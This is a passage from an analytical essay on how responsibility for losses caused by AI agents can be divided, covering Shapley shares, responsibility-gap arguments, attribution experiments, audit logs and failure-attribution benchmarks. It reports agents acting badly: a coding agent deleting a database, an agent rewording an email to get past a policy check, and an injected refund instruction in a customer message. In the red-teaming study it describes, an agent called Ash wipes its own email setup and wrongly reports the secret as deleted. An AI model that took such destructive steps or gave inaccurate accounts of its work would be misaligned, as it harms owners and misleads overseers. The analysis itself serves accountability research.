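If the training is perfectly effective (e = 1), the die gives the same shares as the mechanism. If it is useless (e = 0), the shares are the same as when we take the attempt as fixed. The die seems the best of these models for dividing a bill, because the developer's share depends on e, which researchers can measure. But the mathematics doesn't require us to use it, since all four rows satisfy efficiency and symmetry. They differ only in whom we list as a party and which facts we hold fixed.

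### Splitting an agent

The Shapley value also depends on how many parties there are. Suppose two sub-agents replace the agent. In one design, the records are deleted only if both do their part. In another, either can delete the records alone, and both try.

| Design | Each agent | Agents together | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Two sub-agents, both needed | 5/12 | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
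| Two sub-agents, either sufficient | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

For the second row, there are 24 possible orders. The deployer completes the group only if both sub-agents have joined and the user has not, so the deployer must come third and the user last. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so the deployer's share is 1/12. If all of k sub-agents are needed, the deployer's share is 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which is 1/132 for ten sub-agents.

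A deployer that chooses the architecture can therefore reduce its own share without adding real protection. Requiring two sub-agents to agree may prevent some losses, but copies of the same model will often make the same mistake. A company that answers for the agents has the opposite incentive, to use sub-agents that can each do the job alone. With ten such sub-agents, the agents' combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/6.

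By symmetry, an exact duplicate gets as much credit as the original, and in the last row of the table each gets 1/4. This also counts against a remark in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that an agent which duplicates another's work gets almost no credit.

Game theorists knew about this problem long before AI agents. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies voters who divide their votes between two identities. Suppose three voters have two votes each. If a decision needs all six votes, a voter who splits into two raises their combined share of voting power from 1/3 to 1/2. If it needs five, the share falls to 1/6, and if it needs four, the share doesn't change. Splitting in two can at most double a voter's share, but it can reduce the share by a factor that grows with the number of voters, which would help someone trying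 to avoid blame.

More sub-agents also make the shares harder to calculate, because each one doubles the number of groups to evaluate. Most of these groups never acted on their own, so somebody has to estimate what they would have done. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model scored the work of teams of AI agents three times under settings meant to make its output deterministic. Its verdicts varied on about 5% of the scoring criteria for the full team, and on about 22% for at least one smaller group.

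### Grouping parties by owner

One remedy is to count everything with the same owner as a single party. The Owen value does this in two steps, as *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains. It first divides the total among the groups by the Shapley value, then divides each group's share among its members in the same way. If the two sub-agents form one group, they get 2/3 between them in either design, and the deployer and the user again get 1/6 each.

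The remedy works only if somebody knows who owns what. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study training-data markets where sellers want larger shares. They prove that no rule can both give exact Shapley shares to the identities sellers present and stop sellers from gaining by splitting into several identities. In their simulations, a seller who divided a dataset among three accounts earned 1.60 times the honest payment. Grouping accounts by their true owner removed the gain, but grouping them by the data's recorded source did not, because the three parts had no source in common. A company could likewise run its sub-agents through subsidiaries.

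Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call the use of such subsidiaries a "shell company attack". They solve this by calculating a share for every data point and adding up each owner's total, which doesn't change when other owners reorganise. This method suits data because a data point is a natural smallest unit, but a chain of AI agents has no such unit, since a company can always divide one sub-agent's job between two more. Adding up the sub-agents' shares in the first split above gives 5/6, the distortion that grouping was supposed to remove.

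Even with perfect records, we would have to decide whether the agent belongs to the deployer or the user. If we group the single agent in the running case with the deployer that runs it, the two together guaranteed the loss, so the deployer bears all of it and the user none. If we group the agent with the user instead, the user bears the whole loss and the deployer, which left approvals off, bears none. Coding agents' terms of service point towards this second grouping, since they attribute an agent's conduct to its user. The split is less extreme if we calculate the shares first and then add the agent's to its owner's. The owner then gets 5/6 and the other human keeps 1/6, so the choice of owner still decides who bears most of the loss.

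## Whether AI agents leave a gap in moral responsibility

A rule that adds an AI agent's share of a loss to its owner's share settles who pays. It does not show that the owner is morally responsible for what the agent did, and some philosophers think that nobody is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used similar reasoning against autonomous weapons. Their shared argument runs as follows:

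1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over what led to it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack this control and knowledge over some of what it does.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

This is a moral-agency gap, in which the party that would naturally be responsible is a machine that cannot bear responsibility. It differs from a structural gap, such as the one between the clemency board and the governor, which can arise even if every party is a competent adult.

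### Losing control of a machine

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. By supplying an operating manual that describes what a machine will do, the manufacturer transfers control and responsibility to the operator. A candle needs no manual. People who burn down their own houses with candles are responsible for the fire, but if a candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Sometimes nobody has enough control over an outcome to be responsible for it. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, when every signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself, using pictures of the ground it has already crossed and a record of how difficult each stretch was. If it falls into a hole, no command from the operator led it there, and the programmer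 can say that the method was sound and that the decision depended on what the vehicle had recorded on Mars.

Matthias thinks that programmers have gradually lost control. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction, but a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A machine that keeps learning by trial and error while in use is bound to make errors, and an autonomous agent may make them where its maker cannot see. Matthias also thinks that society cannot do without such machines, so he concludes that moral practice and the law must change.

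An AI agent whose model stays fixed after the developer ships it does not learn this way during use, but the rest of the description fits well. Nobody can tell from the model's parameters what the agent will do, and the Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's database in about nine seconds, which left no time to intervene.

Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system knew they wanted to surrender and had a reason for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers about the system's limits, or if the system had learned to make choices they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The commanding officer is not responsible either, because the officer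 did not control the choice of target. The machine cannot be responsible because punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, since a just war requires that we can hold somebody responsible for the deaths.

### Control over the act or over the risk?

The argument works only if "control" means the same thing throughout. Responsibility does not require control over the particular act. A drunk driver neither controls nor foresees the particular crash, but he is responsible for it because he took the risk of some such crash when he got into the car. Plausibly, no human controls or foresees an AI agent's particular act either, such as a deletion on a given afternoon. But if control over the risk is enough, the developer in the running case had that control, because safety training would have cut the probability of an attempted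 deletion from q₀ to q₁.

Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He thinks that knowing, for example, that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not help to decide who is responsible, because it does not rule out errors. But a developer who knows how often an agent attempts bad deletions knows enough to count as reckless. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for critics who hold that humans are responsible because they knowingly took a risk.

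According to Sparrow, armed forces hold that an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning may cover weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does but don't determine it. He admits that the sense in which the weapon could have chosen differently remains "somewhat mysterious".

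Sparrow's argument therefore works in the running case only if the agent is modelled as a chooser. If the agent is modelled as a loaded die, the comparison with artillery holds. Since the die describes a shipped language model more accurately, his argument gives today's developers and deployers little excuse. He might well agree, because he thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons.

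### Is any blame missing?

Suppose the developer trained the agent well, the deployer switched on approvals and the user read them, but the company lost the records through a fault nobody could have expected. No human is to blame, because taking a risk is not always wrong. Nobody was to blame for the loss of the remote-controlled Mars vehicle either, yet that case does not seem to involve a gap. To establish a gap, one must also show that somebody ought to be responsible.

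Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for killings in war, because killing people without anybody accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. It is much less clear that someone must be responsible for every loss of customer records, since compensation and an explanation might be enough.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. On their definition, a gap exists if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but we cannot blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

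This argument is incomplete, because it shows only that somebody must be open to blame, and that could be the artificial agent itself if it is a moral agent. The argument succeeds for a machine that is not a moral agent, though largely because of what "fitting" means in it. A defender of the gap can use a different definition, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote from Johannes Himmelreich. On this definition, there is a gap when nobody is responsible for what the machine did, although a human who did the same thing would have been. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child than an adult, and that nothing is missing when nobody blames a young child.

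Sparrow uses children to support the opposite conclusion. He argues that child soldiers make decisions but are too young to be responsible for them, which is why he finds child armies especially terrifying. Yet most people would surely blame the adults who armed the children, even though the adults did not control each shot. The example therefore supports looking further back in the chain for someone responsible more than it supports the existence of a responsibility gap.

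Indirect blame can fall on someone other than the person who did the harm. If a driver causes harm because somebody sabotaged the car, for example, the saboteur can be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who use this term, distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an artificial agent does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, safety officers at a factory fail to put a safeguard in place and a machine injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, and the safety officers are to blame.

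Some worry that people could use artificial agents to escape blame. One reply is that anyone who sets up an agent for that purpose is indirectly to blame for what it does. This is a good answer to deliberate abuse, but it does not cover a company that profits from a risky agent without intending to escape blame. To blame that company, we need to show that it breached a duty of care.

Matthias describes a gap in culpability, or blame, but there can also be other gaps in responsibility. There is a gap in moral accountability when nobody can explain to the people affected what happened and why, and a gap in public accountability when institutions cannot explain their decisions to the public. There is a gap in active responsibility when the people who build and use a system do not recognise or cannot meet their duties to prevent harm. The customers in the running case might have good reason to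 blame the deployer, yet find nobody who can explain why the agent attempted the deletion.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose that we worry about gaps in control instead. Moral control is the ability to respond to moral reasons. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A sober driver dazzled by the sun may cause an equally bad accident, but she is not to blame if the risk was acceptable. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a human. Enablers have a duty to prevent control gaps, and they can be to blame for neglecting that duty even before anything goes wrong.

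This approach suits the loaded die. With no safety training and no approval step, the agent in the running case plausibly had a control gap from the day it was deployed, whether or not it ever deleted anything. The approach also doesn't require deciding whether the agent "really" chose.

Who has the duty is less clear when closing the gap takes two parties. Once the developer has shipped the agent without the training, protecting the records takes both the deployer's approval step and the user's careful reading. If people have a duty to do only what they can guarantee alone, neither has a duty to close the control gap, and the structural gap returns in another form. We could avoid this by requiring each of them to do the most they can.

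### Many people who must answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people. He understands responsibility as answerability, and holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they took every reasonable precaution. He models this on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to blame the death on bad luck and walk away. He owes the family an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control.

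Kiener then considers a self-driving car. Carol designed software that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. The car crashes because of both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan must each answer to the victims, and so must any testers, regulators and consultants who contributed. A smaller contribution may make the obligation weaker but does not remove it. Unlike a payment towards a shared bill, one person's answer does not reduce what the others owe.

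This abundance resembles diffusion, but Jiang and Naumov count only parties that could have prevented the outcome alone, whereas Kiener requires only a causal contribution and an obligation. The same event can therefore be a structural gap on their definition and an abundance on his. If the agent in the running case is treated as a loaded die, no human could have guaranteed that the records survived. On Kiener's definition, the deployer must still answer for the loss, and so must the developer if the training would have stopped this attempt.

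The user is a harder case. In another of Kiener's examples, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up, but if it hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have. Only Dan must answer, because the fault in Carol's system never took effect. The user who never saw a prompt seems to be in Carol's position, since the habit of approving everything never took effect either. The user would then not have to answer, which seems fairer than the degree of responsibility of 1/2 that the causal theory assigns.

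Kiener refutes only part of the classic argument. Matthias takes responsibility to mean either that people should be able to explain themselves or that they are open to reactions such as resentment, and he requires control for both. The lorry driver case is a good reason to drop the control requirement for the duty to explain, but not for blame. Many people may therefore owe an explanation for a loss even when nobody is to blame for it.

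Having many responsible people also creates practical difficulties. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. Several people were morally responsible, but it was difficult to find out who was responsible for what. A moral-agency gap is a different problem because there would be no responsible person to find.

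### Making the agent a responsible party

The gap would also close if the AI agent itself could be responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that a party can be responsible only if other people's praise or punishment can affect it mentally or physically, and that current AI systems do not meet this condition. It leaves open whether later systems could meet it, using the example of a person whose cells a scientist replaces one by one with chips that do the same job.

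Many philosophers, however, consider companies moral agents even though companies do not feel pain. Christian List compares AI systems to group agents such as companies. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks report that he would permit powerful companies to operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible for what they do, and that he would require the same of AI systems, "or at least their legal representatives". They reply that if a human representative is enough, there was never much of a responsibility problem, and that naming a representative does not address the lack of control.

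David Copp argues that when every member of a group has an excuse, the group itself must be a moral agent, since it is implausible that nobody is to blame. The three managers whose votes released a product that all of them thought unsafe would be such a case if each had an excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that a group that cannot respond to moral reasons does not gain that ability just because we feel that somebody must be to blame. They add that the same reasoning might make machines moral agents. A better reason to treat a company as a moral agent is that its members can understand criticism and change how it acts. An AI agent has no members, so its developer or deployer would have to make the changes.

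A modeller can easily close the moral-agency gap by stipulation. If the agent in the running case is a chooser, it alone could have prevented the loss, so whether anyone is counterfactually responsible depends only on whether we count the agent as able to bear responsibility. Counting it that way changes nothing about the event. Sparrow thinks people do something similar in practice when they treat children and machines each as either mere tools or full moral agents, and he finds this unconvincing in the case of children. The stipulation also leaves the structural gap among the humans in place, and the responsible party it gives the customers has no money and, as far as anyone knows, no reason to care about blame.

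### How people judge

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 200 laypeople, on responsibility for bail decisions. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions. They assigned more of the duties, such as ensuring that defendants' rights were protected, to the humans.

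*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026) reports five experiments with UK and US participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which a user asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome, and estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. In the first experiment, the AI scored 80.4 for causality and 78.4 for blame, while the user scored 42.2 and 45.0. In the second, letting the AI choose its own goal as well as the means made almost no difference.

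The third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI made the vague request and the human decided to hack. Participants rated the human's blame for hacking at 93.9, compared with 73.8 for an AI that had made the same decision. They also blamed the AI less for making the request (25.9) than they had blamed the human user (49.7).

The fourth experiment added a developer that had not done enough security testing, and the fifth described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out the model's plans. The table compares both experiments with the matching version of the second.

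| Rating | User and AI only | Developer added | AI split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, causality | 50.9 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| User, blame | 49.7 | 36.4 | 28.2 |
| AI, causality | 79.5 | 73.3 | Model 68.7, tool 78.4 |
| AI, blame | 73.8 | 68.5 | Model 69.9, tool 79.3 |
| Developer, causality | – | 81.8 | – |
| Developer, blame | – | 82.2 | – |

Only the user's ratings fell significantly when the story included a developer. This is weaker evidence of a difference between humans and AI than it sounds, because the AI's ratings also fell, by about half as much, and the two changes did not differ significantly on either measure. The researchers also recruited the groups separately. In the developer version, unlike the other, the user left the AI unsupervised to go shopping, though one would expect that to raise the user's ratings. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, adding a developer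 did not significantly change ratings of the user's causality or blame.

The paper suggests that adding a human to the chain affects only how people judge the other humans. But splitting the AI in two, which added no human, lowered the user's ratings even further. People may simply give the user less responsibility when a story has more parties. The Shapley value also gives the user a smaller share when two sub-agents that are both needed replace one, though it divides a fixed total, whereas participants could give everyone a high rating.

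*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* presents its results as running counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible. The results cannot settle whether the gap exists, because Matthias claims that holding humans responsible without enough control would be unjust, and many people may be willing to do it anyway. The participants also blamed the AI heavily, so if their ratings were evidence of who was really to blame, they would also be evidence that the AI was to blame.

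Such experiments are better evidence about how juries and the public will react, because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. They can also reveal judgements we should distrust. Henry Brown made the same request whether the story described the AI as one component or two, so it is hard to see why the description should halve his causal responsibility.

The developer in the fourth experiment was also plainly at fault because, in the story, proper testing could have anticipated the failure. Blaming that developer is consistent with the classic argument, which concerns harm that the makers could neither predict nor control. An experiment on what people think about such harm would need a developer who had tested the system properly and a user who had supervised it carefully.

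## Finding out who did what in a chain of AI agents

In the running case we know the value of every variable. After a real accident, an investigator may know only that the records are gone, and must find out whether approvals were on, what the user asked for, which agent sent the command and what would have happened otherwise. The theories depend on different facts, so a log may establish who caused the loss without helping to show who knew about the risk.

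### What to record

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | Theories that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and permissions, with dates | Which options each party had | Stit, counterfactual responsibility |
| Delegation events and the exact instructions passed on | Who gave whom which task | Influence, Norman and Reed's logic of delegation |
| Warnings, documentation and test results that each party received | What each party knew or should have known | Epistemic stit, degree of blame |
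| Approval requests and the replies | Who had a chance to stop the action | Passive and counterfactual responsibility |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What the agent did and what followed | All of them |
| Model version, saved state and random seed | What would have happened otherwise | Structural causal models, Shapley shares |

An ordinary activity log records little more than the tool calls. In the running case, the deployer may have left approval prompts off months before the deletion, and because no prompt appeared, the user's habit of approving everything had no chance to show. The best evidence of that habit would be the user's replies to earlier prompts, including how long each reply took.

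Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish between logging an action and logging enough to reconstruct it. A log may record that an agent queried a database but not what it asked for or what came back. Or suppose an agent reads customer records and drafts an email, a policy check blocks the email, the agent rewords it, and a human approves the new version before the agent sends it. If the log includes only the reading and the sending, nobody can tell whether the agent was getting round the check. A single missing field can also make a rule impossible to enforce. If a company requires approval for deletions but doesn't log approvals, the rest of the log can't show whether an agent complied.

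The company that keeps the log may also be a party to the dispute. To make tampering detectable, each entry can include a code calculated from the entry before it, so that altering one entry breaks the chain of codes. The entries can also be signed so that outsiders can check them. Each entry has to be signed when it is made, because a signature added after an accident cannot show that nobody changed the log beforehand. Nian and colleagues report that their own software, which checks and logs each tool call before it runs, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the one to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond.

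Telling a model about such records has less predictable effects. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), Ying, Yan and colleagues found that warning a delegating model that it would be held accountable for its sub-agent's actions greatly reduced harmful delegation in one model but backfired in another.

### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log lets an investigator attribute responsibility. For each relevant action, they list the parties in order, from the immediate executor back to whoever started the job. They then find the longest unbroken part of this chain, beginning with the executor, that the investigator could recover from the log.

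- **Attribution completeness** is the fraction of relevant actions for which the investigator can recover the whole chain.
- **Attribution chain depth** is the average number of parties in the recovered part.

In their example, agent A gives a task to agent B. B uses a third-party skill, which is a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, and the skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call to the service, but not that A initiated the task or that B selected the skill while running.

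Suppose a user gave A the job, and we count B as the executor, as Nian and colleagues do. The full chain is B, A and the user. An investigator can recover only B, so the depth for this action is 1 and the chain is incomplete. Logging A's handover to B would raise the depth to 2, but the chain would still be incomplete without the user. Logging the user's request but not the handover would change neither measure, because only an unbroken chain counts.

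The depth of the chain depends on who counts as the executor. The skill called the service, so it arguably belongs at the start of the chain. The depth would then be 0, even though B's name is in the log.

Chain depth is also hard to compare between systems. If every chain in one system has five parties and only three can be identified from its log, the depth is 3 and the completeness is 0. A system with two parties per chain and perfect logs has a depth of only 2. Nian and colleagues sensibly use completeness rather than depth to decide whether a system is auditable.

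Whole chains are difficult to recover in practice. The logging software in a chain reliably records who carried out an action, but not everyone who delegated it. When one company runs an agent and another supplies a skill it uses, each may hold only part of the record. If the logs are missing, an investigator can sometimes use the agents' text to work out which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. It attributed 82–87% of the words and word fragments in a joint text to the right agent, but it cannot show who instructed whom.

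Even a method with a perfect score would not identify everyone responsible. In the running case, the chain goes from the agent to the user, and the log could contain both. The deployer left approvals off but gave no instruction during the job, so it isn't in the chain, and neither is the developer. Nian and colleagues allow for joint outcomes by replacing the chain with a network of parties whose outputs influenced one another, but this network would still omit a safeguard that nobody installed, because it has no output.

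### Which agent made the decisive error?

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, its developers face a narrower version of the same problem. They want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate this, usually by giving a language model the transcript and asking it to identify the agent and the step.

The first benchmark, Who&When, defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. This definition applies the but-for test to each step in turn, so a run has no decisive error if it contains two errors that were each enough to cause the failure.

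Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, take each agent's role into account when defining the decisive error. If one agent makes a mistake that a later agent has the job of catching, the decisive error is the later agent's failure to catch it. Suppose a coding agent attempts to delete records that should be kept, and a reviewing agent approves the deletion. Correcting either step would save the records. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the coding agent's, because it came first, while under Chen and colleagues' definition it would be the reviewer's. Their definition is useful for deciding what to repair, but it depends on a judgement about each agent's duties, and the coding agent would escape blame however reckless its attempt was.

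The two main kinds of dataset are failed runs that people labelled afterwards and failures created by inserting errors into successful runs. Who&When has 184 failures of the first kind. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 come from a system called CaptainAgent and 58 from Magentic-One. Chen and colleagues labelled another 220 failures, for which they kept the full inputs and a working copy of the system. For *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run, inserted an error and let the agents continue, which gave them 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only errors that changed success to failure. The labels are therefore much more reliable, but the method excludes failures with two sufficient causes, which are the hardest to attribute. Inserting errors can also leave traces in the files, and the *BLADE*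 (2026) researchers had to remove information that revealed where the errors were.

When Who&When appeared, the best method identified the right step in only about 14% of runs. Chen and colleagues have since done much better on their own dataset. The table shows the accuracy of an agent that searches the records of a failed run, using a language model that was also given the correct answer to the task.

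| What the investigating model had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record, and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement came from better records. "Outputs only" means the log contained what each agent wrote, but not what it had been given to read or how the system was set up. The instructions and context each agent received are therefore at least as important to log as its replies. Investigators often won't have the correct answer, and without it, accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

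These figures probably understate what is possible now, because the models that Chen and colleagues tested, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), which reports the best step accuracy in its comparison on both parts of Who&When, still finds that every method is markedly worse at naming the step than at naming the agent. When a language model simply screened the Magentic-One logs, it named the right agent in 53% of runs and the right step in 19%.

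Part of this difference arises because a run has fewer agents than steps. In one set of 578 failed runs, the average run had 12.8 turns but three agents, so a random guess would often name the right agent. People also find steps harder to identify. The experts who labelled Chen and colleagues' runs initially agreed less about steps than about agents, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 1 is perfect agreement.

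An accuracy of two thirds is good enough to tell a developer where to look first, but not to decide who pays for a loss. The correct answer in these benchmarks is also always the part of the system that failed, so it can never be the company that switched off approvals.

### Rerunning an agent that behaves randomly

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to attributing failures by reading transcripts, because a reader cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They think anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should restore the agent to an earlier state, change only that thing and see what happens, or use a method validated in this way.

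Counting labels can be misleading. In a set of 24,000 test runs that included attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks that could be classified had reached the agent through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the classified test tasks used that route, so the high share of successful attacks doesn't show that the route is unusually vulnerable. A company that finds one sub-agent involved in most of its failures should likewise check how much of the work that sub-agent does.

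Rerunning a job can mislead an investigator, because a language model may behave differently even if nothing has changed. Suppose the agent in the running case attempts a bad deletion in one job out of 100. An investigator switches approvals on, reruns the job and finds that the records survive. This doesn't show that approvals saved them, because they would probably have survived with approvals off as well. The investigator has to repeat the job many times under both settings and compare the rates, or restart it just after the agent has decided on the deletion. If the job is restarted at that point with approvals on, the records are lost again, because the user approves everything.

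*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) implements this comparison in software. It treats a run as a structural causal model, keeps everything before a chosen step unchanged, and reruns the agent from that step to the end many times. If failures become rarer, this suggests the step mattered. However, rerunning from an early, irrelevant step also repeats the later step that did matter, so the early one seems to matter too. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a detectable difference.

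In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Repeating the step that issues the refund changes nothing because the agent has already decided, so the decision is the last point at which the refund was avoidable. A rule that selects this last point can disagree with the Who&When definition, which selects the earliest correctable error.

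For failures that need two errors, Shah uses the Shapley value. In a test on an artificial model, a run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. When repeated, each step went wrong three times in ten. Repeating both therefore reduces the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, and splitting that reduction of 0.91 equally gives each step a correct share of 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. This is encouraging, but Shah has validated the method only on artificial models, where the right answer is known. The demonstrations also use simulated tools, because repeating a run with live ones could repeat the damage, such as deleting a database.

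Reliably locating the decisive step in a failure takes many reruns. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) continued runs of a coding agent from many points to see where the chance of success disappeared, which took nearly 400 continuations for some runs. Across 60 runs, the decisive step came at a median of 27% of the way through. Nine runs were lost within the first five steps and nine only at the last step. In some runs the chance of success dropped suddenly (a "cliff"), while in others it declined gradually ("erosion"). If an agent's prospects decline gradually over 50 steps, naming one of them as the decisive error exaggerates its importance.

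Restoring the earlier state exactly is also difficult, and reruns that agree with one another may still not match what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated system at 24 points and restarted it from identical copies. They used a fixed program in place of a language model to avoid the model's unpredictability, but the simulated tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restarted from the same point always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies had started the sequence of random numbers from the beginning, while the original was already partway through it. Saving the position in the sequence removed every difference.

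The differences never changed the final score in this experiment, and nobody has measured how much they would affect a real model. The randomness may be impossible to restore for models that run on a provider's servers. Shah notes that the output of these models varies even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

Rates from reruns suit theories that use probabilities, such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness. They are less useful for the but-for test, which concerns one particular run. An investigator can rerun the agent with and without safety training to estimate q₀ and q₁, and from them the probability that training would have stopped a given attempt. That calculation assumes that training never provokes new attempts, which separate reruns cannot confirm. Separate reruns also cannot show whether training would have stopped the attempt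 that actually destroyed the records.

### The deleted mail server

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented case. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break AI agents that had their own email accounts, chat channels and control of a virtual computer. One researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash, though she was not its owner, and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email.

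Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She asked for the reset and confirmed it when Ash checked with her again. Ash then wiped its own email setup and said it had reset the account. The owner, who had not known about any of this, had to reinstall the mail software. The email containing the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

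An investigator who relied on Ash's report would have thought the secret was gone. This is a good reason to log the results of tool calls instead of accepting an agent's description of them.

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault but leave the question open. They mention the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the agent framework and the provider of the model. The theories can at least narrow this down. Suppose the owner first chooses whether to restrict the agent, the requester then chooses whether to confirm the reset, and finally the agent chooses whether to carry it out. The email setup is lost only if the owner sets no restrictions, the requester confirms and the agent goes ahead.

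| Theory | Agent as mechanism | Agent as chooser | Agent as loaded die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stit | Requester | Agent | Nobody |
| Counterfactual responsibility | Owner, requester | Owner, requester, agent | Owner, requester |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 for each human | 1 for each of the three | 1 for each human |
| Shapley value | 1/2 for each human | 1/3 for each of the three | 1/2 for each human |

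Either human alone could have prevented the loss, so this case, unlike the running case, has no structural gap. Chancy stit would also put the requester in the empty cell of the first row, because confirming kept the loss possible and refusing would have ruled it out.

Ash asked for confirmation, but apparently nothing technical prevented it from resetting the account without any. If we treat Ash as an agent that makes choices and include that option, the requester could not have guaranteed that the email setup survived, so she is no longer counterfactually responsible. Under the causal theory, her degree of responsibility is still 1, provided that Ash would in fact have waited for confirmation.

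The accounts of delegation disagree even more. In Norman and Reed's logic, the requester is responsible for the reset because she told Ash to do it and Ash deliberately did it. Under Porter's principle, the owner and the developers are responsible instead, because they decided to hand tasks to Ash and set its limits. The requester had no authority to delegate anything to Ash. Porter's answer seems better for the owner's customers, if there had been any, while Norman and Reed's seems better for the owner.

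Responsibility also depends on what the parties knew. The requester knew that she was confirming a drastic step. The owner did not know about the request but had joined a study that invited people to attack the agents, and so was aware of the general risk. Accepting that risk would look reckless outside an experiment, but it was the purpose of this study.

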